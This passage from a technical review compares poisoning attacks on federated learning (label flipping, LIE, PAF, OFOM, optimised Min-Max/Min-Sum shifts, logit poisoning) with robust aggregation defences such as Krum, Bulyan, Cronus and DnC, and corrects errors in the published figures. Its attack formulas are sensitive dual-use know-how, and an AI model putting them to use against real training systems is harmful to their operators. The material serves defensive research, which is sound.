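| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 74 / 75 | 16 / 18 | 12 / 20 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | 44 / 52 | 52 / 52 | 40 / 46 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 14 / 14 | 12 / 13 | 14 / 15 |

Krum lost the most accuracy in three of the five tests. On Fashion-MNIST its error reached 90 percent, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Seeing the benign models helped the attacker a lot against the trimmed mean with logistic regression, but hardly at all against Krum. False labels usually raised error by only a few points, though they raised the trimmed mean's error by 20 points on the tissue images. A more sophisticated data-poisoning attack took ten days on a graphics processor to produce 240 bad training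 examples, which raised the error of the robust rules by at most two points.

These losses occurred with well under half the number of malicious clients that the rules tolerate in theory. On MNIST, the attacks started to work when about 10 to 15 percent of clients were malicious, and they generally did more damage as that share grew. Krum did not always follow this pattern. In one test, its error was lower with 10 percent malicious clients than with 5 percent. Fang and colleagues suspect that this is because Krum relies on a single client's model in each round.

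The absolute number of malicious clients mattered as well as their share. With the share fixed at 20 percent, the attack on the median did more damage when the system had more clients, likely because more malicious clients give the attacker a better estimate of the direction. In a test with the trimmed mean, the attacker guessed the direction correctly for 72 percent of parameters with 50 clients and 76 percent with 100.

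The table shows results for the final model. When Fang and colleagues instead kept the model with the lowest test error from any round, the attack with partial knowledge raised the test error of the MNIST network by 5 points under the median, rather than 22. Under Krum, the error still rose by 59 points.

The strength of the attacks also depends on whether the attacker knows the aggregation rule. Updates designed for the trimmed mean raised the median's error by 7 points but had no effect on Krum, presumably because an update with every parameter at the edge of the benign range is far from the benign updates overall. Updates designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error by 3 points and the median's by 5.

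Fang and colleagues also tried to stop the attacks with a validation set of 100 examples on the server. For each client, the server computed the global model with and without that client's contribution, then excluded the 20 clients whose contributions increased the loss the most. With logistic regression on MNIST, this lowered the trimmed mean's error under attack from 23 to 12 percent, the same as without an attack. Krum's error fell only from 72 to 58 percent.

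## Experiments at the tolerated maximum: the Cronus study

In the previous section, attack designers chose the number of malicious clients themselves, but Chang and colleagues based it on the aggregation rule. For every rule, they gave the attacker the largest share of clients below the breakdown point, tried several attacks, and kept the most damaging result. Every existing rule they tested lost most of its accuracy on at least one dataset. They also proposed a defence called Cronus, in which clients share predictions instead of model parameters, and report that it lost at most about two percentage points of accuracy. Later attacks designed for shared predictions have done more damage.

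### How many malicious clients each rule faced

The experiments use the MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Purchase datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers from Google Street View, and Purchase contains online customers' shopping records, sorted into 100 classes. Chang and colleagues fixed the number of benign clients for each dataset and added malicious ones, as an attacker could by registering fake accounts.

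| Rule | SVHN, 32 benign | MNIST, 28 benign | Purchase and CIFAR-10, 16 benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 1 (6%) |
| Median | 31 (49%) | 27 (49%) | 15 (48%) |
| MwuAvg, MwuOpt | 31 (49%) | 27 (49%) | 15 (48%) |
| Krum | 29 (48%) | 25 (47%) | 13 (45%) |
| Bulyan | 9 (22%) | 8 (22%) | 4 (20%) |
| Cronus | 31 (49%) | 27 (49%) | 15 (48%) |

The numbers for the median, Krum and Bulyan match the limits derived earlier. The percentages are shares of all clients, benign and malicious.

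If a rule fails this test, it has failed against no more malicious clients than it is designed to tolerate. Either its guarantee doesn't apply for some other reason, such as noisy updates, or the guarantee holds but is too weak to protect the model's accuracy.

### The attacks

Chang and colleagues ran four attacks. The first is **label flipping**, a form of data poisoning in which all malicious clients change their labels in the same way. The second is the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*, which they call **LIE**. They used the February 2019 formula, so their shifts are somewhat larger than the corrected formula allows.

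In the third attack, **PAF**, every malicious client sends the benign mean plus a vector of arbitrarily large values. In theory, this is close to the worst case for the median at its tolerated maximum, although Chang and colleagues call the attack naive. It pushes the median to the most extreme benign value in every parameter, as in the earlier example with 32 benign clients.

The Cronus study introduces the fourth attack, **OFOM**. *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) expands the name as "one far one mean". The attack targets rules that weight each client by its distance from the average. In MwuAvg, the server starts with equal weights and computes the average $\bar u$. It then multiplies each client's weight by $e^{-\lVert \bar u-u_i\rVert}$, computes the new weighted average, and repeats these steps until the average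 settles. MwuOpt works similarly but computes the weights from a logarithm of each client's share of the total distance.

Suppose four benign clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. One malicious client sends 101, which brings the average of the five values to 21, and a second sends exactly 21, which leaves the average unchanged. The second malicious client is at distance zero from the average, so it keeps its full weight. The benign clients are at a distance of about 20, so the server multiplies their weights by $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths. The first malicious client, which moved the average, also loses its weight, so the server returns the second's value of 21.

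Blanchard and colleagues used the same trick in 2017 against the simple distance rule that Krum replaced. OFOM needs only two malicious clients, or 6 percent of the total if 32 are benign, so the breakdown point of one half that Chang and colleagues list for the weighted rules is wrong. It rests on the assumption that malicious updates lie further from the average than benign ones, which does not hold under OFOM. A test with 31 malicious clients shows that the weighted rules fail, but not that two are enough to break them.

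### Accuracy with and without an attack

The table gives the accuracy in percent without an attack and under the strongest of the attacks, with the name of that attack.

| Rule | SVHN | MNIST | Purchase | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.9 → 0.9 (OFOM) | 96.7 → 9.6 (PAF) | 93.3 → 1.1 (PAF) | 88.4 → 11.3 (PAF) |
| Median | 94.8 → 14.5 (LIE) | 96.5 → 91.5 (PAF) | 93.0 → 12.5 (PAF) | 89.1 → 15.1 (PAF) |
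| MwuAvg | 93.9 → 0.9 (OFOM) | 97.2 → 25.3 (OFOM) | 93.6 → 1.8 (OFOM) | 86.2 → 14.2 (OFOM) |
| MwuOpt | 94.4 → 0.7 (OFOM) | 97.4 → 12.7 (PAF) | 92.5 → 1.1 (OFOM) | 87.6 → 12.8 (OFOM) |
| Krum | 89.6 → 16.2 (LIE) | 93.3 → 89.9 (label flipping) | 72.1 → 49.6 (LIE) | 84.5 → 18.0 (LIE) |
| Bulyan | 94.5 → 15.5 (LIE) | 96.9 → 94.1 (LIE) | 92.8 → 81.8 (LIE) | 89.0 → 75.6 (LIE) |
| Cronus | 91.1 → 89.8 (label flipping) | 95.2 → 93.7 (label flipping) | 89.6 → 88.0 (label flipping) | 80.1 → 78.0 (LIE) |

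The median lost between 74 and 81 points on three of the four datasets, even though it returned a value within the benign range for every parameter. Theory predicts a large error here, and the experiment shows that the error is large enough to ruin a real network.

With the maximum number of malicious clients the median tolerates, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 15.1 percent under PAF but only to 61.2 percent under LIE. If updates were normally distributed, the two attacks should do similar damage. With 15 malicious and 16 benign clients and the formula in the paper, PAF would then move the median by about 1.8 standard deviations and LIE by about 1.6. Real updates may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which could explain the difference. PAF can push the median to such a value, whereas LIE cannot push it beyond the value the malicious clients send.

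Krum did badly under LIE because, as Chang and colleagues report, it selected the malicious update in most rounds. This agrees with the condition in the previous section. With 29 malicious clients out of 61, the shift was about 1.8 standard deviations, and Krum would accept a shift of up to about 5.4. Krum also did badly without an attack. On Purchase it reached 72.1 percent, while clients that trained alone averaged 76.3 percent.

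Bulyan kept most of its accuracy on three datasets but lost 79 points on SVHN, although only 22 percent of clients were malicious. The formula for LIE gives a larger shift on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 (0.55 standard deviations instead of 0.39), which may be part of the reason. The experiments also used different networks, a small convolutional network for SVHN and a 100-layer DenseNet for CIFAR-10.

MNIST seems too easy to be a good test. Only the plain average and the two weighted rules lost more than five points on it. Chang and colleagues make the same point about LIE. But Fang and colleagues' attack on the median lowered a neural network's accuracy on MNIST by over 20 points with only 20 percent malicious clients, although the data was heterogeneous. The "strongest attack" in the table is therefore only the strongest of four, and a better attack might do more damage with fewer clients.

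The rules did not all face the same number of malicious clients, so their accuracies cannot always be compared directly. On Purchase, Bulyan kept 81.8 percent accuracy against four malicious clients, and the median kept 12.5 percent against 15. The median might have done as well as Bulyan against four, but Chang and colleagues did not test this. When two rules faced different numbers of malicious clients, they can be compared only if the one that faced more did better. Cronus kept 88.0 percent against 15, so it would very likely have beaten Bulyan against four as well, at least under these attacks.

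### Errors in the published figures

Several details of the study do not fit together.

- **The plain average.** Its listed breakdown point is $1/n$. One malicious client out of $n$ is exactly that share, so the average was tested at its breakdown point and not below it. The largest number below it is zero, which would have left nothing to test.
- **OFOM against the average.** OFOM needs two malicious clients, but the paper gives the average only one, and the appendix repeats that number. If the single client sent just the remote update, OFOM would be the same attack as PAF.
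- **LIE against the average.** On SVHN, LIE reduced the average's accuracy from 95.9 to 14.8 percent. With one malicious client out of 33, the formula gives a shift of 0.04 standard deviations, which moves the average by about 0.001. It is hard to see how this could ruin a model, so these runs may have had more malicious clients or a larger shift.
- **The median on Purchase.** Chang and colleagues measure robustness as the accuracy under the strongest attack divided by the accuracy without one. They give 0.75 for the median on Purchase, but 12.5/93.0 is 0.13. The figure of 0.75 matches the median's accuracy under LIE, 69.3 percent, which was not the strongest attack.
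- **The weighted rules.** According to the text, these rules withstand every attack except OFOM. But PAF reduced MwuOpt to 12.7 percent on MNIST, and label flipping cost MwuAvg 30 points on Purchase and MwuOpt 25.
- **Cronus.** Its worst accuracy on MNIST is 93.7 percent in one table and 95.0 in another. The main text gives its largest losses on Purchase and CIFAR-10 as 0.4 and 4.8 points, whereas the tables give 1.6 and 2.1.
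- **Accuracies below chance.** Three of the results on SVHN are below 1 percent, far less than the 10 percent expected from random guessing. The paper describes these results as close to random guessing.

Both weighted rules also had surprisingly high accuracy under LIE, staying above 91 percent on SVHN. With 31 malicious clients out of 63 and the shift from the formula, the malicious updates should be closer to the average than the benign ones are, so a rule that gives closer updates more weight should give the malicious ones more weight.

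These problems cast the most doubt on the figures for the plain average and the weighted rules. The rules that failed still count as failures, and correcting the ratio on Purchase makes the median look worse. Chang and colleagues also report only one figure for each combination of rule and attack, with no measure of how much results vary between runs, so small differences in the tables mean little.

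### Cronus: sharing predictions instead of parameters

Chang and colleagues blame the failures on the size of the updates. The network for Purchase has about 718,000 parameters, and an attacker can push all of them slightly in a harmful direction. In Cronus, clients never send parameters. The method requires a public, unlabeled dataset (10,000 examples in the experiments) and works as follows.

1. Each client trains its own model on its own data, without any contact with the others.
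2. The client applies its model to the public examples and sends the server its predictions. For each example, these are a list of probabilities, one per class.
3. The server combines the clients' predictions for each example with a robust rule and sends the results back.
4. The client continues training on its own data together with the public examples, using the combined predictions as labels. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

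Training a model on the predictions of others is called knowledge distillation. Since clients exchange only predictions, their models can have different architectures.

Sharing predictions does not necessarily reduce the amount of data sent. For Purchase, 100 probabilities for each of 10,000 public examples make a million numbers, more than the network's 718,000 parameters. Using a random 2,000 of these examples each time cut this to 200,000 numbers and lowered accuracy by only about one point. The server combines the predictions for one example at a time, so it works with 100 dimensions instead of 718,000.

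The robust rule comes from work by Diakonikolas and colleagues on estimating the mean of corrupted data. To move the average without sending obvious outliers, malicious clients must all push in the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction. The server therefore finds the direction of greatest variance and removes the predictions furthest from the average along it. In the experiments, the server twice removed a fraction $\epsilon/2$ of the predictions, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of clients that are malicious.

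For example, suppose five benign clients give an image a probability of 0.9 of showing a cat, and four malicious clients give it 0. The average is 0.5, so the benign predictions are 0.4 away from it and the malicious ones are 0.5 away. The server removes two of the malicious clients, which raises the average to 0.64, and then removes the other two.

Chang and colleagues cite a theorem that limits the error of this method to a constant times $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$, whatever the number of dimensions. They list a breakdown point of one half for Cronus, but the bound can't hold up to that point, because the minimum error for any rule grows without limit there, whereas $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$ never exceeds $0.71\sigma$. The theorem also requires on the order of $(d/\epsilon)\log d$ clients, where $d$ is the number of classes. For Purchase this is about 950 if the hidden constant is one, but the experiment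 had 31 clients. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good experimental results of Cronus.

Its cost without an attack is considerable on some datasets.

| Dataset | Each client alone | Federated averaging | Cronus | Cronus, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 87.5 | 95.9 | 91.1 | 89.8 |
| MNIST | 92.8 | 96.7 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Purchase | 76.3 | 93.3 | 89.6 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.8 | 88.4 | 80.1 | 78.0 |

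Cronus scores lower than federated averaging by 8.3 points on CIFAR-10, 4.8 on SVHN, 3.7 on Purchase and 1.5 on MNIST. Chang and colleagues call this reduction slight, which is fair for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10. An operator using Cronus for protection would accept this reduction all the time, even if no attack ever came.

The first column of the table, accuracy from training alone, is a useful baseline for judging the robustness of Cronus. Clients who ignored the server would have a perfect robustness ratio of 1, because no attack could reach them. In Cronus, clients keep their own models and always train on their own data, so they would have some of their accuracy under attack even without taking part. Under attack, Cronus improved accuracy over training alone by only 2.3 points on SVHN and 0.9 points on MNIST. The gains of more than 11 points on Purchase and CIFAR-10 are much better evidence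 that the defence works.

Another reason for doubt is that the study tested Cronus with the maximum number of malicious clients but without an attack designed for it. LIE, PAF and OFOM all target model parameters, and PAF and OFOM depend on sending a very distant vector, which is impossible if the server accepts only probabilities. On three of the four datasets, label flipping, the simplest of the four attacks, hurt Cronus most.

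### Attacks designed for shared predictions

Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, filled this gap. They used 20 clients, nine of them malicious, which is the most that is still less than half. In their system, FedDistill, the server trains its own model on the clients' combined predictions and sends it to the clients, who continue training from it. All clients have data from the same distribution, and the attacker sees the benign clients' predictions.

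Predictions are harder to poison than parameters even if the server just averages them. Two lists of probabilities can differ by at most $\sqrt2$, so the attacker can't send an arbitrarily large error. With nine malicious clients who all sent the same random label for each image, plain averaging lost only 3.3 points on CINIC-10, an extended version of CIFAR-10.

The attacker can do better by choosing the label carefully. Suppose the benign clients give the correct class an average probability of $p$ and some wrong class $q$. If all $m$ malicious clients give the wrong class a probability of 1, the correct class still has the higher average only if

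$$p-q>\frac mb .$$

To keep the attacker from changing an image's label, the benign clients need a margin of 0.18 when 3 of the 20 clients are malicious and 0.82 when 9 are. With 9, the attacker can therefore change the label of any image unless the benign clients are very confident about it. As the malicious share approaches one half, they would have to be almost certain.

Roux and colleagues propose two ways to choose the wrong class. Their loss maximization attack (LMA) picks the class with the lowest probability in the benign clients' predictions. Their class prior attack (CPA) picks the class least similar to the one the benign clients predict. Similarity is measured by how a pretrained model's predictions vary together. The table gives the accuracies with nine malicious clients. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 80.2 percent on CINIC-10 and 87.7 percent on CIFAR-10.

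| Attack | CINIC-10, average | CINIC-10, Cronus rule | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, Cronus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 76.9 | 76.6 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| LMA | 54.6 | 71.1 | 73.4 | 80.6 |
| CPA | 45.9 | 65.9 | 68.4 | 74.5 |

The Cronus rule lost 13 to 14 points under CPA, compared with the two points at most in the original study. It still helped a lot, since averaging lost 34 points on CINIC-10. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs, the Cronus rule fell from 69.0 to 43.9 percent, but the results of individual runs varied widely. (The dataset headings in the appendix table with this result appear to be swapped.)

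These figures probably overstate how vulnerable Cronus itself is. Roux and colleagues tested its rule inside FedDistill, where clients adopt the server's model, whereas clients in Cronus keep their own. Their losses are also measured relative to plain averaging, so they include any loss the rule causes without an attack. They concede that an attacker is unlikely to have the pretrained model they used for CPA. However, the Cronus rule still lost 7 to 9 points under LMA, which does not need a pretrained model.

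Their own defence, ExpGuard, also uses clients' behaviour in earlier rounds. The server scores how far each client's predictions deviate over the whole public dataset and reduces the weights of clients that keep deviating. Combined with a filter like Cronus's, ExpGuard held accuracy at 79.2 percent on CINIC-10 and 85.5 percent on CIFAR-10 under CPA.

Roux and colleagues then weakened this defence with an attack they call "hiding in plain sight". For each image, the malicious clients all copy the most harmful prediction that any benign client made. As in *A Little Is Enough*, no single prediction is unusual, and the harm comes from nine clients repeating it. The attack reduced ExpGuard's accuracy to about 73 percent on CINIC-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 66.8 percent without an attack to 46.4 percent. Plain averaging did slightly better than ExpGuard against these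 hidden attacks.

Weights that build up over time can also lower accuracy. When Roux and colleagues combined ExpGuard with the exact filter from Cronus, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under CPA was 2.3 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for the Cronus filter alone. If the server misclassifies benign clients as outliers even once, multiplying the weights makes the mistake permanent, much as OFOM does with the weighted rules. However, the same table repeats a column of CINIC-10 results under CIFAR-10, so the 2.3 percent figure may be an error.

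Other studies of attacks on shared predictions used fewer malicious clients and a server that simply averages. In *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), malicious clients give the most likely class for each example the lowest score and move every other class up one place, so the second most likely class becomes the first. With 50 clients and heterogeneous data, accuracy on SVHN fell from 78.7 percent to 71.1 with 10 percent malicious clients, 65.3 with 20 percent and 58.2 with 30 percent. When 30 percent of clients were malicious, sending zeros lowered accuracy further, to 55.4 percent. On CIFAR-10, reordering lowered accuracy only about one point more than sending random numbers did, so most of the harm seems to come from losing good predictions and little from the order of the scores.

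Their follow-up, *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024), gives the second most likely class a high score $S$ and every other class $-S$. The malicious clients alter only the scores they send, so their own models stay accurate. In the earlier attack, these clients also trained on false answers. If the reported averages include their models, part of the measured drop in accuracy came from the attacker's own models. The new study therefore measures the accuracy of benign clients separately, and Tang and colleagues report that the new attack lowers accuracy more than the old one did.

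Yu and colleagues combine both ideas. Their attacker shuffles the scores differently for each class, to destroy the information about which classes resemble one another, and then multiplies them by a constant. They tested this attack on MNIST in three systems with up to 30 percent malicious clients. One of the systems, DS-FL, which sharpens the averaged predictions, withstood the attack with 10 and 20 percent malicious clients but not with 30 percent.

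The multiplication works only because clients in these systems send logits, the raw scores that a network computes before it converts them to probabilities. Logits have no upper limit, so a malicious client can increase its influence on the average by sending larger ones, just as it can with parameters. A server that accepts only probabilities removes this advantage. Yu and colleagues found the third system, FedDF, the most resistant, and attribute this partly to its conversion of scores to probabilities. But they also write that FedDF's clients send their models and the server computes the scores itself, so it is unclear how a malicious client could shuffle the scores.

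## Experiments below the maximum: optimised attacks and smaller shares

Chang and colleagues gave the attacker as many clients as each rule tolerates but relied mostly on existing attacks. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead kept the malicious share at 20 percent in most tests and searched in every round for the most harmful update that the rule would accept. On CIFAR-10, these attacks lowered accuracy by 37 to 46 points under Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median.

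### Pushing an update as far as the rule allows

The attacker starts from the mean of the benign updates, $\bar g$, and moves away from it in a harmful direction $p$. Every malicious client sends

$$u=\bar g+\gamma\,p ,$$

where $\gamma>0$ sets the size of the push. An attacker who can't see the benign updates estimates $\bar g$ from the malicious clients' data.

It is hard to optimise the direction and the size together, because most robust rules are not differentiable. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore fix the direction and search only for $\gamma$. They try three directions:

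- **Inverse unit vector**, $-\bar g/\lVert\bar g\rVert$, which points straight back against the benign mean.
- **Inverse sign**, $-\mathrm{sign}(\bar g)$, which moves every parameter back by the same amount.
- **Inverse standard deviation**, $-\sigma$, which lowers every parameter, and lowers it most where benign updates differ most.

Several earlier attacks fit this formula. *A Little Is Enough* shifts along the standard deviation (upwards instead of downwards), with $\gamma$ calculated in advance from the client counts. *Fall of Empires* uses the reversed mean $-\epsilon\bar g$, which is the inverse unit vector with $\gamma=(1+\epsilon)\lVert\bar g\rVert$.

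If the attacker knows the aggregation rule, the best $\gamma$ depends on how that rule handles outliers. Against Krum, it is the largest value at which Krum still selects the malicious update. Against Multi-Krum and Bulyan, it is the largest value at which all $m$ malicious updates are selected. The median and the trimmed mean never reject a whole update, so the attacker picks the $\gamma$ that moves the result furthest from the benign mean.

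To find $\gamma$, the attacker simulates the rule, increasing $\gamma$ if the update passes and decreasing it if the update fails, and halving the step each time. In the earlier example with seven clients, the benign mean is (2, 2) and two malicious clients attack Krum. With the inverse sign as the direction, they send $(2-\gamma,\,2-\gamma)$. A search that starts at $\gamma=2$ fails there and at 1.5 and 1.25, succeeds at 1.125, and converges to about 1.21. Fang and colleagues' search halves $\gamma$ until the first success, so it would stop at 1.

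The search needs a good starting value because, as printed in the paper, it can only reach values between 0.5 and 1.5 times that value. If it started from 4 in this example, it would never find an update that Krum accepts.

### Min-Max and Min-Sum: attacks on an unknown rule

An attacker who doesn't know the rule can still assume that it removes updates far from the others. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr propose two limits on the malicious update $u$ for this case. **Min-Max** requires that its distance to the furthest benign update is no larger than the largest distance between two benign updates:

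$$\max_i\lVert u-u_i\rVert\le\max_{i,j}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert .$$

**Min-Sum** compares sums of squared distances:

$$\sum_i\lVert u-u_i\rVert^2\le\max_i\sum_j\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2 .$$

In both, $i$ and $j$ run over the benign clients, and the attacker takes the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies the condition.

The Min-Sum condition is simpler than it looks. With $b$ benign updates, the left side equals $b\lVert u-\bar g\rVert^2$ plus the total squared distance of the benign updates from their mean. The sum for a benign client $i$ equals $b\lVert u_i-\bar g\rVert^2$ plus the same total. The condition therefore reduces to

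$$\lVert u-\bar g\rVert\le\max_i\lVert u_i-\bar g\rVert ,$$

so the malicious update may be as far from the benign mean as the furthest benign update is. In the seven-client example, this gives $\gamma=0.71$. Min-Max gives 0.82, and the attack tailored to Krum gives 1.21.

If benign updates had many independent, normally distributed parameters, both conditions would allow a shift of about one standard deviation per parameter. With 10 malicious clients out of 50, the formula in *A Little Is Enough* gives a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, or 0.47 in its uncorrected version, so the new attacks could shift each parameter two to four times as far.

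Neither condition contains $m$, so adding malicious clients does not allow a larger perturbation when the attacker sees the benign updates. The added clients send copies of the same vector, which can still increase the damage because the copies together carry more weight in the aggregation.

### Results with 20 percent malicious clients

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, Purchase with 80 and MNIST with 100. All clients took part in every round and had data from the same distribution. The table gives attack impact in percentage points for attackers who cannot see the benign updates. Each cell lists the impact of the attack tailored to the rule, then of Min-Max, then of Min-Sum. The CIFAR-10 results are for AlexNet, an older convolutional network. Without an attack, it reached about 67 percent accuracy under most rules and 53.5 percent under Krum.

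| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Purchase | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 43.1 / 13.7 / 30.2 | 60.8 / 61.1 / 61.0 | 24.1 / 0.7 / 25.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 35.3 / 31.7 / 30.4 | 18.2 / 19.8 / 16.4 | 15.6 / 15.0 / 12.6 |
| Bulyan | 34.6 / 40.6 / 41.1 | 28.4 / 28.0 / 30.3 | 8.2 / 5.1 / 7.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.0 / 38.7 / 27.9 | 22.2 / 26.8 / 14.6 | 10.6 / 8.9 / 8.5 |
| Median | 39.1 / 34.1 / 39.5 | 14.1 / 13.4 / 12.6 | 4.1 / 3.4 / 2.0 |

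Keeping the aggregation rule secret gives little protection. In most rows, the better of Min-Max and Min-Sum comes within a few points of the tailored attack or beats it. Each figure is an average of three runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

The direction matters more. On CIFAR-10, the attack on Multi-Krum lowered accuracy by 36.8 points with the inverse standard deviation but only 14.2 with the inverse unit vector. On MNIST, attacking Krum with the inverse unit vector raised accuracy by 4.7 points. To choose a direction, the attacker can simulate a small federation on the malicious clients' own data. With 20 malicious clients, for instance, the attacker treats all 20 as benign and adds four simulated malicious ones. The direction that did the most harm in these simulations also did the most harm in the full system.

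The direction of the perturbation may also explain why the new attack did more damage to the trimmed mean than Fang and colleagues' attack, which already pushes every parameter to the edge of the benign range. On CIFAR-10, with full knowledge, the new attack lowered accuracy by 45.8 points and Fang and colleagues' by 15.8. Fang and colleagues' attack pushes against the current direction of training, which can change from round to round, whereas the inverse standard deviation perturbation lowers every parameter in every round, so its effects add up.

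The paper's introduction overstates how much the new attacks improve on older ones. Its main example, which matches the results for Bulyan on CIFAR-10, compares losses of 11.8 and 30.0 points from the two older attacks with 45.6 and 44.5 from the new ones. But only the new attackers in that comparison could see the benign updates. Without that access, the new attacks caused losses of 34.6 and 41.1 points.

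Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also used a very simple attack, sending enormous malicious updates, to break Fang and colleagues' validation-set defence, which compares the global models with and without each client. If the server computes both models with a robust rule, the rule removes all the malicious updates in both cases, so leaving one out changes almost nothing. All clients then get similar scores, and the defence fails to remove some of the enormous updates. Accuracy fell to random guessing on every dataset with equal amounts of data per client.

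### Damage as the malicious share grows from 5 to 24 percent

In a further test, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr varied the malicious share from 5 to 24 percent. They probably stopped at 24 percent because of Bulyan, which tolerates 11 malicious clients out of 50, 19 out of 80 and 24 out of 100. That share is Bulyan's maximum on Purchase and MNIST, and one client above it on CIFAR-10. For Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, it is about half the maximum.

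Even the default of 20 percent is therefore close to Bulyan's maximum. On CIFAR-10, Bulyan lost 45.6 points to a fully informed attacker with 10 of 50 clients, one below its limit. Chang and colleagues had measured a loss of only 13 points at the limit. The stronger attack explains only part of the difference, since Bulyan lost 33.8 points in the new test even when the attacker used only the shift from *A Little Is Enough*. The rest must come from the network and the training set-up.

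Krum failed far below its limit. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy dropped to 10 percent, the same as random guessing, when 5 percent of the clients were malicious. That is two or three clients out of 50, and Krum should tolerate 23. On Purchase, Krum also dropped to random guessing, with 5 percent malicious clients under the tailored attack and 10 percent under Min-Sum. The other rules lost more accuracy as the share of malicious clients increased.

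The conditions derived earlier for normally distributed updates show why Krum behaves differently. The table compares, in standard deviations per parameter, the largest shift Krum accepts with the furthest an attacker can move the median on average.

| Malicious clients out of 50 | Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| 23 | 3.96 | 1.43 |

Krum returns a single update, so when it selects a malicious one, the server applies the whole shift. Three malicious clients can already move the model by a full standard deviation, which was enough to ruin Baruch and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network, and seven more add little. The median moves only slightly at first, but each additional malicious client moves it further.

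How much accuracy an aggregation rule loses also depends on the data. FEMNIST contains characters handwritten by 3,400 people, each acting as one client. On this dataset, Min-Max lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy from 86.6 to 7.1 percent without access to the benign updates. No attack without this access lowered Krum's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. Benign updates differ so much on FEMNIST that the Min-Max condition allows a very distant malicious update, which Krum discards. Multi-Krum averages many updates and apparently includes some of the malicious ones.

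### Weaker attacks when the server samples clients

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with a server that samples 10 of the 50 clients per round. As in the earlier sampling calculation, 10 of the 50 clients were malicious. The attacks did less damage against every rule.

| Rule | All 50 clients per round | 10 of 50 clients per round |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 43.6 | 34.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 36.8 | 22.2 |
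| Bulyan | 45.6 | 28.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Median | 40.9 | 20.3 |

These impacts are for AlexNet and a fully informed attacker who uses the tailored attack. The paper's explanation is that many rounds contain very few malicious clients. The numbers support this, since in 8 percent of rounds a random sample includes no malicious clients, and in 35 percent it includes at most one.

Sampling should help the attacker, because malicious clients sometimes make up half of the sample. Training ran for 1,200 rounds, so this should have happened about 22 times, and in each of those rounds the attacker could have moved the median as far as they liked. A loss of 20 points suggests that the attack didn't exploit these rounds. The search for $\gamma$ has an upper limit, so it doesn't try arbitrarily large updates. An attacker who waited for such a round and then sent a huge update would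 probably do much more damage.

### Divide-and-conquer and the attack designed against it

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also propose a defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), which applies the idea behind the Cronus filter to the updates themselves. The updates have too many parameters for the calculation, so the server uses a random subset of those parameters.

1. The server picks 10,000 parameters at random and subtracts the mean of all updates from each update.
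2. It finds the direction of greatest variance and scores each update by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
3. It removes the $m$ updates with the highest scores and averages the rest, using all their parameters.

The server can repeat the first two steps with other random subsets and keep only the updates that pass every time. In the tests, running these steps once was enough.

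DnC detects distant malicious updates well but close ones poorly. In the seven-client example, it removes both malicious updates at (−12, −12) and returns (2, 2). If they are at (1, 1) instead, the benign updates (2, 3) and (3, 2) are further from the overall mean along the critical direction, so the server removes those two and returns (1.4, 1.4), which is worse than the plain average of (1.71, 1.71).

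A lemma in the DnC paper guarantees that the server can separate malicious and benign updates if the squared distance between their means is at least $6\sigma^2/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the malicious share and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance in any single direction. When 20 percent of clients are malicious, the mean of their updates must stay within about $5.5\sigma$ of the benign mean to avoid this guarantee. Min-Max and Min-Sum shift each parameter by about one standard deviation, which adds up to a distance of about $100\sigma$ over 10,000 parameters. DnC should therefore catch them easily, although the lemma applies to whole distributions and the server has only 50 updates.

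Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed an attack specifically for DnC to test it fairly. The attacker knows the algorithm and all the benign updates, but not which parameters the server will pick, and looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which DnC keeps every malicious update. This attack did the most damage to DnC on the three datasets with homogeneous data, lowering accuracy by 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, 1.8 on Purchase and 1.9 on MNIST.

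The improvement on CIFAR-10 is large. On Purchase and MNIST, a less well-known rule, adaptive federated averaging, was already nearly as good. It discards updates whose angle to the average is unusual, and it lost at most 3.4 points on Purchase and 2.5 on MNIST, but 47 on CIFAR-10.

DnC failed on FEMNIST when the attacker could see the benign updates. Accuracy fell from 86.6 to 7.3 percent, because the benign updates point in many directions. When the attacker could not see them, accuracy fell by at most 12.7 points. All the tests of DnC used 20 percent malicious clients, so there is no evidence of how it performs when the share is near one half.

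### Training a malicious model instead of choosing a direction

*Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that does not use a fixed direction. The attacker predicts the next global model by extrapolating from past rounds, then trains it to misclassify the malicious clients' data while changing its parameters as little as possible. If necessary, the attacker shortens the resulting update so that it is no further from the predicted update than the malicious clients' honest updates are.

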